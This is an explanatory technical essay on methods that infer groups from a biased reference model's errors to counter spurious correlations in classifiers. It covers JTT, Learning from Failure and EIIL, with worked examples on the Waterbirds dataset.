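# Inferring groups from a biased model's errors as an implicit definition of spurious features

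## What is a spurious feature, and why infer groups from a model's mistakes?

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as the name of an animal to a photograph. Developers usually make one by training a neural network on correctly labeled examples. Training adjusts the network until it predicts those labels, and the network can use any pattern that helps, including patterns that have little to do with the task. A *spurious feature* predicts the label in the training data, but the classifier should not rely on it because the link fails elsewhere or is irrelevant to the task. The *core feature* is the one people want the classifier to use, such as the bird itself in a picture of a bird.

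Spurious features are common in ordinary data. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in which most "butterfly" pictures also show flowers and most pictures of a tench, a freshwater fish, show a fisherman holding it. The paper also cites networks trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on metal tokens specific to each hospital. Such a network can perform very well at the hospitals that supplied its training data but be of little use at others.

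When people know which feature is spurious, they have fairly good methods for training a model not to rely on it. Since about 2020, researchers have also worked on the case where nobody has identified the feature, starting from the mistakes of a weak or deliberately biased model. They take their terms and measures of success from the case where the feature is known.

### Waterbirds

The standard example is the Waterbirds dataset, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from another. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. The label is the type of bird, and the background is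 the *spurious attribute*, the property of each image that carries the spurious feature. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background and 5% on the other.

A *group* is a subset of the data, usually one combination of label and spurious attribute. Two bird types and two backgrounds give four groups, which divide the 4,795 training images very unevenly:

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Type of example | Accuracy of a model that reads only the background |
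|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | aligned | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | conflicting | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | aligned | 100% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | conflicting | 0% |

Some papers list these group sizes under the wrong names. Kirichenko and colleagues swap the two bird types, as does *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021). Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, give waterbirds on land as the smallest group, with 56 images. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) lists all four sizes consistently with that.

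An example is *aligned* if the spurious feature points to the correct label and *conflicting* if it points to the wrong one. The terms are short for "bias-aligned" and "bias-conflicting", which Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) use in *Learning from Failure*. They call an example bias-aligned if the unintended rule classifies it correctly, and bias-conflicting if the rule misclassifies it. In Waterbirds, where the unintended rule is "water means waterbird", 4,555 training images are aligned and 240 are conflicting.

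### How a good average can hide a useless model

Ordinary training is called *empirical risk minimisation*, or ERM. The developer picks a loss, a number that is large when the model's prediction is bad. Training then searches for the model with the smallest average loss over all *n* training examples, regardless of which group each example belongs to.

Now take an imaginary model that ignores the bird completely and predicts "waterbird" for every water background and "landbird" for every land background. It gets all the aligned images right and all the conflicting ones wrong, so its accuracy on the training set is

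$$\frac{3{,}498 + 1{,}057}{4{,}795} = \frac{4{,}555}{4{,}795} \approx 95\%.$$

That average accuracy would be decent for a bird classifier, yet the model misclassifies every landbird over water and every waterbird on land. These errors barely lower the average because the two conflicting groups together make up only 5% of the data. If the model instead classified every waterbird on land correctly, its average accuracy would rise by only 1.2 percentage points.

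For this reason researchers report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g} \; \frac{\text{number of correct predictions in group } g}{\text{number of examples in group } g}.$$

For the imaginary model this is zero.

In the Waterbirds test set, Sagawa and colleagues split each bird type evenly between the two backgrounds, because the rare groups would otherwise be too small to measure. The background-only model's unweighted accuracy on this set would be exactly 50%. But when they report average test accuracy, they weight each group by its share of the skewed training set, which raises that model's accuracy to 95%. So an average accuracy of 97% on Waterbirds is only about two points higher than that of a model that ignores the bird.

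Real networks fall between the imaginary model and a good one. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network with ERM until it fitted the training data perfectly, and it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. When they stopped after one epoch (one pass through the training data), the scores were 93.8% and 6.7%, very close to those of the background-only model.

The 60% figure varies between studies, though. For ERM on the same dataset, *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) starts from a worst-group accuracy of 57.3%, while Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% after they searched extensively over training settings and kept the model with the best worst-group score on separate validation data. A gain over ERM therefore means little unless we know how carefully the researchers tuned the ERM model.

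A network with a low worst-group score may still have learned about birds. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on their own version of the data, again with 95% of birds on the matching background, and it reached 73.8% accuracy on the worst group. When they showed the same network birds on a plain grey background, its worst-group accuracy rose to 93.7%. The network had learned the core feature, but the background was overriding it. This suggests that changing the training can sometimes fix the problem without new kinds of data.

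### Other datasets with the same structure

Three more datasets are common in this literature. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities' faces. The label is whether the person is blond, the spurious attribute is gender, and the smallest group is 1,387 blond men. MultiNLI has pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The spurious attribute is the presence of words such as "never" and "nobody", because the people who wrote the sentences tended to use them for contradictions. In CivilComments the task is to tell toxic online comments from harmless ones, and the spurious attribute is the mention of a demographic identity, such as a religion.

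CelebA is less clear-cut than Waterbirds. If "woman" is taken to predict "blond" and "man" to predict "not blond", then women who are not blond are conflicting examples, but they are also the largest of the four groups, with 71,629 images. The association is much stronger for men, since only 2% of the men in the training set are blond, while 24% of the women are. Because conflicting examples are not always rare, a method that looks for rare examples will not necessarily find them.

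Researchers still use the same scheme of label, attribute and worst group, and not only for classifiers. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) applies it to AI agents that choose between a web search and a Python interpreter. In training, a text cue accompanied the factual questions, which the agent usually solved by searching. When the experimenters later appended that cue to a mathematics question, the agent searched the web although the task required code.

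### Training for the worst group

If every training example comes with a note of its group, one can change what training aims at. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, is the method that Sagawa and colleagues studied, and it minimises the loss of the worst group in place of the overall average:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta), \qquad L_g(\theta) = \frac{\text{sum of the losses on the training images in group } g}{\text{number of training images in group } g}.$$

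Here $\theta$ is the model's adjustable numbers, and $L_g(\theta)$ is the model's average loss on group $g$. The maximum is the highest average loss of any group, and training searches for the $\theta$ that minimizes it. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss during training, and scales each image's effect on the model by its group's weight. After training, the model is not given the group of a new image.

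Group DRO may not improve on ERM when the network is large, because a large network can fit all of its training images perfectly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, partly by memorising them. Every group's loss is then near zero, so the highest group loss is about the same as the average and group DRO has almost nothing to correct. In this situation, group DRO and ERM both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group in CelebA. To prevent such a perfect fit, Sagawa and colleagues had to stop training early or penalise large parameter values. In their final comparison on Waterbirds, after a search over such settings, group DRO reached 91.4% on the worst group against 63.7% for ERM, but its average accuracy was lower, at 93.5% against 97.0%.

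Most of the benefit seems to come from knowing the groups, and less from group DRO itself. Idrissi and colleagues tried a much cruder method, discarding training examples at random until every group was as small as the smallest one. On Waterbirds, this leaves 56 images per group, or 224 out of 4,795. Ordinary training on those images gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%, about level with the 87.1% they measured for group DRO. The exception was MultiNLI, where group DRO did much better.

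### What group labels cost

So the group labels are valuable, and for Waterbirds they required no extra annotation, because the people who pasted the birds onto the backgrounds knew which background they had used. Such labels are usually harder to get. In their survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) call it a strong assumption that group information is available during training.

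Group labels take a lot of work to collect. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) notes that to get the groups in CivilComments, annotators must mark each comment with every demographic identity it mentions. The dataset tracks eight identities and has about 269,000 training comments, so judging each identity separately would take more than two million yes-or-no judgements. Sometimes collecting the information would be illegal or inappropriate. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) mentions privacy limits and adds that some sensitive attributes are hard to define.

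The labour of annotating groups is easier to reduce than the knowledge it requires. *SpurCon* (2026), a training method for medical images, needs ten hand-annotated images per group and estimates the spurious attribute for the rest. But the annotators of those images must already know what to look for, and I suspect that reducing the labour further would not remove that requirement.

Identifying a spurious feature can itself take research. Nam and colleagues recall that researchers had to synthesise images in which texture and shape conflicted to find out that networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture. In a hospital, there may be too many candidates. Creager and colleagues list the device, hospital and department as information that often comes with a medical image, and nothing in the records shows which of these defines the groups that matter. *Reproducibility study on how to find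 Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, a 2026 comparison of correction methods, still describes group labels as rarely available in practice.

Even a rough guess at the spurious attribute can help. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment with "wearing lipstick" in place of the gender label, added four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses, and ran group DRO over all 64 resulting groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the true attribute and 37.8% for ERM. This approach still required someone to suspect that gender, or something close to it, was the problem.

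One could avoid using groups by protecting the model against every possible subset of a certain size, which in practice means training on whichever examples currently have the highest loss. Liu and colleagues tested such a method on Waterbirds and got 75.9% worst-group accuracy, only slightly better than the 72.6% they got with ERM. The high-loss examples kept changing during training, and waterbirds on land never made up more than about a tenth of them. We need a narrower idea of which examples belong together.

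### Reading the groups off a model's failures

Nam and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Creager and colleagues all draw that narrower idea from the behaviour of a first model. They train a *reference model*, which is limited or deliberately biased so that it relies on the spurious feature, and examine its mistakes. Suppose it behaves exactly like the imaginary model that reads only the background. Its *error set*, the training examples it misclassifies, is then exactly the 240 conflicting images. Since the bird labels are known, a misclassified waterbird must be on land and a correctly classified one must be on water, and the same reasoning sorts the landbirds. This identifies all four groups without anyone having labelled a background or even thought of backgrounds, and a second model can then be trained to do well on the groups where the first one failed. An actual reference model never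 separates the groups this cleanly. And because no person has named the spurious feature, whatever the reference model relies on is treated as spurious.

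## How do these methods turn a model's errors into groups?

Developers don't start with a reference model that relies only on the background, so they have to approximate one using the same images and labels they would use for ordinary training. They then have to decide how to use the reference model's mistakes to train the second model. Nam and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Creager and colleagues did this differently, but their methods are more alike than their formulas suggest.

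A small invented training set makes these methods easier to compare. It has 100 photographs: 48 waterbirds on water, 47 landbirds on land, 2 waterbirds on land and 3 landbirds on water. That makes 95 aligned images and 5 conflicting ones. A network trained on these images by ERM that uses only the background will give a probability of about 0.95 to the bird that the background suggests, so the correct label gets about 0.95 on every aligned image and about 0.05 on every conflicting one.

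### Learning from Failure: two networks at once

Nam and colleagues train two networks side by side. The first, *B*, is the reference model, and they bias it on purpose. The second, *D* for "debiased", is the one they keep. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of training images.
2. Adjust *B* to lower a special loss, the generalised cross entropy, on that batch.
3. Give each image a weight that depends on how badly each network does on it, and adjust *D* to lower its weighted ordinary loss.

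The ordinary loss for classifiers is the *cross entropy*. If a network gives the correct label a probability *p*, the cross entropy is CE = −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. So ordinary training puts a lot of pressure on a network to fix its worst mistakes. *Generalised cross entropy* reduces that pressure:

$$\mathrm{GCE} = \frac{1 - p^{q}}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1.$$

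Here *q* is a setting that the developer chooses. As *q* approaches zero the formula turns into ordinary cross entropy. To find out what a larger *q* does, differentiate with respect to the network's parameters θ:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{GCE}}{\partial \theta} = -p^{\,q-1}\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial \theta} = p^{q}\,\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{CE}}{\partial \theta}.$$

The loss multiplies each image's usual effect on training by $p^q$, so images that the network classifies confidently and correctly keep almost all of their influence, while images that it gets wrong lose most of theirs. Nam and colleagues took the loss, and the value *q* = 0.7, from earlier work on training with wrong labels, where it was meant to keep a network from fitting labels that contradict the rest of what it has learned. In *B*, the images that lose influence should be the conflicting ones.

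Under ordinary cross entropy, each image in the invented set has a pull on the network's reliance on the background that is proportional to 1 − *p*. The 95 aligned images increase that reliance with a total pull of 95 × 0.05 = 4.75, and the 5 conflicting images decrease it with a total pull of 5 × 0.95 = 4.75. These cancel, so ERM settles at 0.95. With *q* = 0.7, the aligned images keep 96% of their pull and the conflicting images keep only 12%, so the totals become 4.58 and 0.58. The aligned images' total pull is now about eight times larger, so *B* relies even more on the background.

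The weight of each image in the training of *D* is

$$W = \frac{\mathrm{CE}_B}{\mathrm{CE}_B + \mathrm{CE}_D},$$

where CE<sub>B</sub> and CE<sub>D</sub> are the two networks' cross entropies on that image. The weight is near 1 if *B* does much worse than *D* and near 0 if *B* does much better. At the very start, when both networks are guessing, every weight is about one half.

Suppose *B* has reached the probabilities above while *D* is still at chance, with *p* = 0.5 for every image. An aligned image then gets a weight of 0.07 and a conflicting one a weight of 0.81. The 5 conflicting images are 5% of the data but get 38% of the total weight.

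To preserve this advantage, the special loss has to keep making *B* more confident for as long as *D* is learning. Suppose *D* improves until it gives every correct label a probability of 0.9. If *B* is still at 0.95 on the aligned images, the weight of each aligned image rises to 0.33 and the conflicting images' share drops to 13%. If *B* has reached 0.99 on the aligned images and 0.01 on the others, the share is still 37%.

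Learning from Failure gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 instead of assigning it to one of two groups, and the weight changes during training. To keep these changes from destabilizing training, Nam and colleagues compute the weights from a moving average of each image's past losses.

They also tried using the biased network as RUBi does. RUBi, an earlier method for answering questions about pictures, uses a biased model's output to mask the main model's predictions during training. They compared the methods on Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits from 0 to 9 in which 99% of the training images show the digit in the colour assigned to it. On test images where colour was unrelated to the digit, ERM reached 50.3%, the RUBi rule 52.4% and the weights 74.0%. The benefit of a biased reference model therefore depends heavily on how the second model uses it.

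### Just Train Twice: one list of errors

Liu and colleagues proposed a simpler procedure, *Just Train Twice* or JTT, with no special loss and no second network running alongside. In the first stage they train a reference model by ERM for *T* epochs, stop, and record every training example that it misclassifies. This is the error set *E*. In the second stage they train a new model to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,\ell_i(\theta), \qquad c_i = \lambda \text{ for the errors in } E, \quad c_i = 1 \text{ for all other examples},$$

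where $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the new model's loss on example *i*. The factor λ says how many times more an error should count than any other example. In practice they put λ copies of each error into the training set and one copy of everything else, and then run ERM again. With λ = 1 the method is just ERM.

On the invented set, the reference model misclassifies the 5 conflicting images. Choosing λ = 19 gives 95 copies of them, as many as there are aligned images. The images with water now include 48 waterbirds and 57 landbirds, and those with land include 38 waterbirds and 47 landbirds. The background barely predicts the label any more, so the second model has to rely on other features. λ needs some care, because at λ = 100 there would be 500 copies, and the background would mismatch the bird in 84% of the enlarged training set. A model could then do well by learning the reverse of the old rule.

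Liu and colleagues tried several values of *T* and λ on each dataset and kept the combination with the best worst-group accuracy on separate validation data:

| Dataset | Epochs for the reference model (*T*) | Maximum epochs for the final model | Copies of each error (λ) | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60 | 300 | 100 | 1 |
| CelebA | 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.1 |
| MultiNLI | 2 | 5 | 6 | none |
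| CivilComments | 2 | 5 | 6 | 0.01 |

*Weight decay* penalizes large parameter values, which makes it harder for a network to fit unusual examples. On Waterbirds, the real error set also contained many aligned images, so a λ of 100 did not simply reverse the rule. Based on the precision and recall that Liu and colleagues report, the error set contained roughly 260 of the 4,795 training images. A hundred copies of each make up about 85% of the second model's training data.

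*T* matters because a large network trained for long enough makes no errors on its training data, which leaves the error set empty. If training stops too soon, the network has not learned even the background properly, and its mistakes are close to random. Liu and colleagues varied *T* from 20 to 100 epochs on Waterbirds, and the final model's worst-group accuracy was high between 40 and 60 epochs and lower on either side.

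Dagaev and colleagues proposed a close relative of JTT at about the same time. Their method uses the reference model's confidence to weight each example. It keeps JTT's two separate stages but replaces the list of errors with graded weights like those of Learning from Failure.

### EIIL: environments that contradict each other

Creager and colleagues started from a different branch of research, *invariant learning*. It uses *environments*, which are parts of the data that differ in how strongly the spurious feature is linked to the label. Photographs from two countries would be two environments if 90% of the waterbirds in one country were on water and 60% in the other. An invariant learner looks for features that have the same relationship to the label in both. Their method, *environment inference for invariant learning* (EIIL), is for cases where nobody has recorded useful environments.

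A model first turns an image *x* into a representation Φ(*x*), which may be a long list of numbers or a single score. Let the label *y* be 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird. The *environment invariance constraint* requires that

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid \Phi(x)=h,\; e_1\,] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid \Phi(x)=h,\; e_2\,]$$

for every possible value *h* and every pair of environments $e_1$ and $e_2$. In plain words: take all the images that the model represents in the same way, and count what fraction of them are waterbirds. That fraction must be the same in every environment. A model that represents only the background breaks the rule in the two-country example, because water is stronger evidence of a waterbird in the first country. A model that represents the shape of the beak should satisfy it.

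A useless model can satisfy the constraint too, for instance by representing all images identically when both environments have the same share of waterbirds. Invariant learners therefore also require good predictions. *Invariant risk minimisation*, or IRM, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. Multiply the model's output score by a number *w*, and find out how the average loss $R^e$ in environment *e* changes as *w* moves away from 1:

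$$\text{penalty}_e = \left|\, \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \,\right|_{w=1}.$$

A large penalty means the model is too confident or not confident enough in that environment, and a different scale for its scores would work better there. If the model's scores are right in every environment, the penalty is zero in all of them.

IRM takes the environments as given and changes the model until the penalty is small. EIIL begins by doing the reverse: it keeps the reference model as it is and changes the environments until the penalty is as large as possible. In steps:

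1. Train a reference model, usually by ERM, and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. Give every training image *i* a number $q_i$ between 0 and 1, its degree of membership in environment 1. Its membership in environment 2 is $1-q_i$. These numbers start at random, and the algorithm adjusts them step by step to increase

$$\left|\frac{d}{dw}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i\,\ell_i(w)\right| + \left|\frac{d}{dw}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (1-q_i)\,\ell_i(w)\right| \quad \text{at } w=1,$$

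where *N* is the number of images and $\ell_i(w)$ is the reference model's loss on image *i* after the rescaling.

3. Put each image into environment 1 with probability $q_i$ and otherwise into environment 2.
4. Train a new model from scratch on these two environments with an invariant learner. Creager and colleagues used IRM on one dataset and group DRO on others.

The $q_i$ here has nothing to do with the *q* of generalised cross entropy.

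### What the most informative split looks like

Step 2 searches for the split on which the reference model appears least reliable. Creager and colleagues' Proposition 1 describes this split in the ideal case where the model uses only a spurious feature *z* with two values, such as a background of water (*z* = 1) or land (*z* = 0). In this case, one split that violates the invariance constraint as strongly as possible puts the images where *z* agrees with the label into one environment and those where *z* disagrees into the other.

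The proof compares the fraction of waterbirds in the two environments for each background. Among pictures with water, the fraction is 1 in the environment where bird and background agree and 0 in the other. Among pictures with land, the fractions are 0 and 1. Both differences are 1, the largest possible. Conversely, given this split, a model that uses only *z* violates the constraint as much as any model can.

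Environments that people design may be far less informative than inferred ones. Creager and colleagues calculated the difference for another coloured version of the digits, with two classes (0 to 4 and 5 to 9) and two colours. The dataset comes with two training environments, in which colour agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time. For a model that reads only colour, the fractions in the constraint differ by 0.1 between these environments. Splitting the examples by whether colour agrees with the label raises the difference to 1. This fits their finding that IRM did slightly better with the inferred environments than with the supplied ones.

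The proposition assumes a reference model that ignores the core feature completely. If the reference model uses both bird and background, as ordinary networks do on Waterbirds, the inferred split may still be useful, but Creager and colleagues don't guarantee that it violates the constraint as much as possible.

### Why this comes down to splitting by errors

If the reference model uses only the background, the images it gets wrong are the ones whose background disagrees with the label. But step 2 is not defined in terms of errors, so it is not obvious that its search for a split should separate the images the model gets wrong from those it gets right.

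The connection between errors and groups is clearest in a shortcut that Creager and colleagues used for CivilComments, where the search over 269,000 comments took too long. The shortcut puts comments with similar scores from the reference model in the same bin. Within each bin, it assigns the comments with label 1 to one environment and those with label 0 to the other, because this maximizes the difference between the two environments' fractions of label 1.

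In the invented set there are only two bins. The water bin has 48 waterbirds and 3 landbirds, and the land bin has 47 landbirds and 2 waterbirds. The rule separates the two kinds of bird in each bin, but it does not say which part of the water bin should join which part of the land bin. There are two possibilities:

- The 48 waterbirds join the 2 waterbirds, and the 3 landbirds join the 47 landbirds. This is a split by label, and it reveals nothing about the background.
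- The 48 waterbirds join the 47 landbirds, and the 3 landbirds join the 2 waterbirds. One environment now has the 95 images that the reference model gets right, and the other has its 5 errors.

The binned criterion gives both the same score. As printed, the rule puts every example with label 1 into the same environment, which would produce the useless split by label. But Creager and colleagues add that other splits are equally good, and that for a very confident reference model the rule is related to splitting by errors. They report that on CivilComments the rule separated the comments that the reference model classified correctly from those that it misclassified.

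The original penalty from step 2 breaks the tie. Take a model with one output score and the usual logistic loss, which is cross entropy for two classes. Let $m$ be the score in favour of the correct label, so that $m$ is positive if the model is right and negative if it is wrong. The loss on one image after rescaling is $\log(1+e^{-wm})$, and its derivative at *w* = 1 is

$$-\frac{m}{1+e^{m}}.$$

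This derivative is negative for every correctly classified image and positive for every misclassified one, because more confidence would help on the first and hurt on the second. The penalty adds up the derivatives within each environment and takes the absolute value of each total. Positive and negative terms in the same environment cancel, so the penalty is largest when all the negative terms are in one environment and all the positive ones are in the other. This separates the correctly classified images from the misclassified ones, whatever the reference model has learned.

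In the invented set, each aligned image contributes −0.147 and each conflicting one +2.797. These contributions sum to zero over all 100 images because ERM has already found the best scale for the score. Dividing the images by label gives a penalty of 0.03, and dividing them by errors gives 0.28. So for two-class problems, EIIL's search and JTT's list of errors divide the data the same way, apart from any imprecision in the search.

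The two methods differ in the second stage. IRM averages the loss within each environment, so the 5 conflicting images together count as much as the 95 aligned ones, as they do in JTT with λ = 19. IRM's penalty also discourages the model from using any feature whose relationship to the label changes between environments, and here the background's relationship reverses completely. Group DRO would instead concentrate on whichever environment currently has the higher average loss.

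Even with good environments, invariant learning may not produce a good second model. Creager and colleagues point out that IRM has been proven to work only under restrictive assumptions, such as linear relationships and many environments. They also cite a large comparison of image classifiers in which neither IRM nor other invariant learners consistently beat ERM.

### Keeping the reference model biased

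These methods fail if the reference model learns the core feature. Once *B* recognises birds, conflicting images no longer have high losses, and the error set fills up with images that are difficult for some other reason. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways to prevent this, which either stop the network from learning more than the first feature it picks up or use a network that cannot represent any other feature.

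The simplest way to keep the model biased is to stop training it early. JTT relies on this, and Creager and colleagues found that EIIL also worked better on Waterbirds when they did not fully train the reference model. They suspect that networks focus on easy features such as background colour early in training. The drawback is that someone has to choose when to stop. Mucsányi and colleagues note that a network trained for one or two epochs with ordinary cross entropy could replace the biased network in Learning from Failure, but that researchers usually prefer a gradual mechanism to such a cut-off.

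In JTT, other settings reinforce the effect of early stopping. For Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues selected a weight decay 10,000 times as strong as the one they selected for plain ERM, and a learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, a hundredth as large. Sixty epochs with these settings train the model much more gently than sixty ordinary epochs, so one cannot carry *T* over to another setup without the other settings. Liu and colleagues used the same weight decay and learning rate for the final model, but trained it for longer.

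The alternative is a biasing loss, and Nam and colleagues tested how much theirs contributes. They ran Learning from Failure again with ordinary cross entropy for *B*, on Colored MNIST and on a set of object photographs in which the type of image corruption, such as fog or snow, predicted the object. Accuracy on test images without the spurious link was:

| Training method | Colored MNIST | Corrupted photographs |
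|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.3% | 22.7% |
| Learning from Failure, *B* trained with ordinary cross entropy | 49.9% | 25.2% |
| Learning from Failure, *B* trained with generalised cross entropy | 74.0% | 41.4% |

Without the special loss, almost all of the benefit disappears. The training curves for Colored MNIST suggest that this is because an ordinary network partly learns the digits. It classified about half of the conflicting images correctly, while the biased network was close to random guessing on them.

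This result comes from images with artificial colours and corruptions, and the best *q* seems to vary a lot between datasets. When Liu and colleagues tuned Learning from Failure for their own comparison, they chose *q* = 0.5 for Waterbirds and CelebA, 0.1 for MultiNLI and 0.00001 for CivilComments. The last value makes the loss practically identical to ordinary cross entropy, so on CivilComments either amplifying the bias did not help or any benefit did not show up in the validation results.

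A third approach limits what the reference model can represent. Mucsányi and colleagues describe ReBias, a 2020 method by Bahng and colleagues, whose reference model for images can only process small patches. In their experiment with digits on coloured backgrounds, that model processed one pixel at a time, so it could detect colours but not the shape of a digit. It scored 100% on test images with the usual colours and 10%, which is chance for ten digits, on images with random colours. Such a model cannot learn to use the core feature, however long it trains. For recognising actions in videos, the reference model received single frames, so it could use the scenery but not movement.

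ReBias trains the main network to produce outputs that are statistically independent of the reference model's outputs, rather than inferring groups from the reference model's errors. Training pushes the reference model to match the main network as closely as its limited design allows, while pushing the main network away from the reference model. One could still use the same restricted models to collect an error set.

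A restricted design requires the developer to know roughly what kind of feature is spurious. A one-pixel model is a good choice if that feature is colour, but it would be no use if it were the outline of a fisherman. Early stopping and generalised cross entropy rely on the less specific assumption that the network learns the spurious feature first. Nam and colleagues call this a yes-or-no kind of knowledge.

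### Weak learners in language processing

Researchers working on language had used deliberately weak models before these three methods appeared, and Nam and colleagues mention several examples. For questions about pictures, Cadene and colleagues trained a model that received the question but not the picture, so it could answer only by exploiting patterns in the data, such as the most common answer to "What colour is the banana?". For deciding whether one sentence follows from another, He and colleagues trained a model only on features already known to cause problems. Clark and colleagues built similar "bias-only" models for several tasks and combined their outputs with those of the main model during training.

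These designs all require knowledge of the specific bias. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest a more general version for text, a *bag-of-words* model, which uses how often each word occurs in a text but ignores word order. If such a model can label a sentence pair correctly because the second sentence contains "never", the main model should not learn much from that pair. A transformer (the standard type of language model) with very few layers would serve a similar purpose, since it can only learn simple relationships.

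Liu and colleagues list two other language methods among those most similar to JTT, and neither needs a description of the bias. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues (2019) looked for "forgettable" examples, which a model either never learns or learns and later gets wrong, and trained the model further on those. Utama and colleagues (2020) weakened their first model by training it on only a small sample of the data, instead of limiting the training time or the network. They reasoned that a model with few examples will pick up superficial patterns first.

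### Why JTT collects its errors only once

The method that trains on whichever examples currently have the highest loss, and that did little better than ERM on Waterbirds, needs no separate reference model. Its name is *CVaR DRO*, after the conditional value at risk, a measure from finance of how bad the worst cases are on average. It minimises

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \max_{S:\,|S|=\alpha n}\; \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i\in S}\ell_i(\theta),$$

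where *n* is the number of training examples and *S* can be any subset that contains a fraction α of them. The maximum is the average over the αn examples with the highest losses, so at any given step the other examples have no influence.

If every group makes up at least a fraction α of the data, no group's average loss can exceed this value, even if the groups are unknown. But this guarantee covers every collection of high-loss examples, including ones that have nothing in common, and protecting them all makes training focus less on the groups that people care about.

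Liu and colleagues checked which examples CVaR DRO was training on. On Waterbirds, the best α was 0.2, which selects 959 images at a time. The selection could easily have included all 56 waterbirds on land, but at some points in training it contained as few as a fifth of them. JTT's error set contained nearly 90% of them and did not change once collected. On CelebA, the best α equaled the share of blond men in the training set. Blond men made up a slightly larger share of the selection than of JTT's error set, but the selection was so small that it included only 13% of the blond men in the training set, compared with nearly 95% for JTT.

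To find out whether the constant reselection was to blame, Liu and colleagues built a version of JTT that lies between the two methods. They trained the reference model for 50 epochs and collected its errors as usual. Then, during the training of the second model, they replaced the error set every *K* epochs with the second model's own current errors. They tuned all other settings again for each *K*. On Waterbirds the results were:

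| When the error set changes | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never (standard JTT) | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| Every 50 epochs | 93.1% | 88.6% |
| Every 30 epochs | 91.4% | 86.8% |
| Every 20 epochs | 86.3% | 72.1% |
| Every 10 epochs | 89.2% | 77.1% |

From this, Liu and colleagues conclude that keeping the error set fixed appears to be critical, at least on Waterbirds. Their results support the weaker claim that replacing the set too often is harmful. Replacing it every 10 or 20 epochs makes the result much worse, and at 20 epochs it is no better than the 72.6% they measured for ERM. But replacing it every 30 epochs makes no difference, and every 50 epochs gives the best result in the table. They do not report how much these figures vary between runs, so the 1.9-point lead at 50 epochs may be chance, as may the better result at 10 epochs than at 20.

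They leave open why frequent changes hurt, but the invented set suggests one explanation. After some training with 19 copies of each conflicting image, the second model starts to recognise birds and classifies those 5 images correctly. At the next update, those images drop out of the error set. The training data return to 95 aligned images and 5 conflicting ones, so the background becomes useful again. The model goes back to relying on it, the 5 images return to the error set, and the cycle repeats. Longer intervals would give the second model time to learn the birds thoroughly before the set changes.

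If this is right, which model's errors a method uses matters more than how often it updates them. Learning from Failure recomputes its weights at every step but avoids this cycle, probably because *B* never trains on the weights and keeps failing on the conflicting images however well *D* does. CVaR DRO and the modified JTT use the errors of the model they are correcting, so those errors stop indicating the spurious feature as soon as the correction works.

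Creager and colleagues had similar difficulties when they tried alternating between updating the environments and updating the new model, and found no benefit. They also mention the conceptual problem that the final model should be invariant across all the environments produced along the way, not just the latest pair. Creager (2023) adds in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* that a rudimentary attempt to run all of EIIL several times in a row was unstable. Mishra and Liu did get a repeated version to work in 2022, using a procedure they derived from an information-theoretic analysis of how much information about the label is in the reference model's representation in the larger environment.

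## What does "spurious" mean if the reference model decides?

Nam and colleagues call a dataset biased if some attribute other than the target almost determines the label and a rule that uses this attribute is not one the developer intends. Whether an example is aligned or conflicting depends on this unintended rule, $g_b$. But their algorithm has no access to $g_b$ or to the developer's intentions. Like JTT and EIIL, it uses a trained reference model $f_b$ instead, which changes the meaning of "spurious".

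### The definition written out

With $f_b$ as the reference model, an example with input $x$ and label $y$ gets the group

$$e(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f_b(x)\neq y,\\ 0 & \text{if } f_b(x)=y.\end{cases}$$

JTT's error set consists of the training examples with $e=1$. In Waterbirds, the inferred groups are pairs of predicted and actual bird type, so the prediction $f_b(x)$ replaces the background label. The spurious feature is then whatever $f_b$ computes from the image to make its prediction. This may be the background, or a mixture of scenery, plumage and lighting that people wouldn't recognise as one feature.

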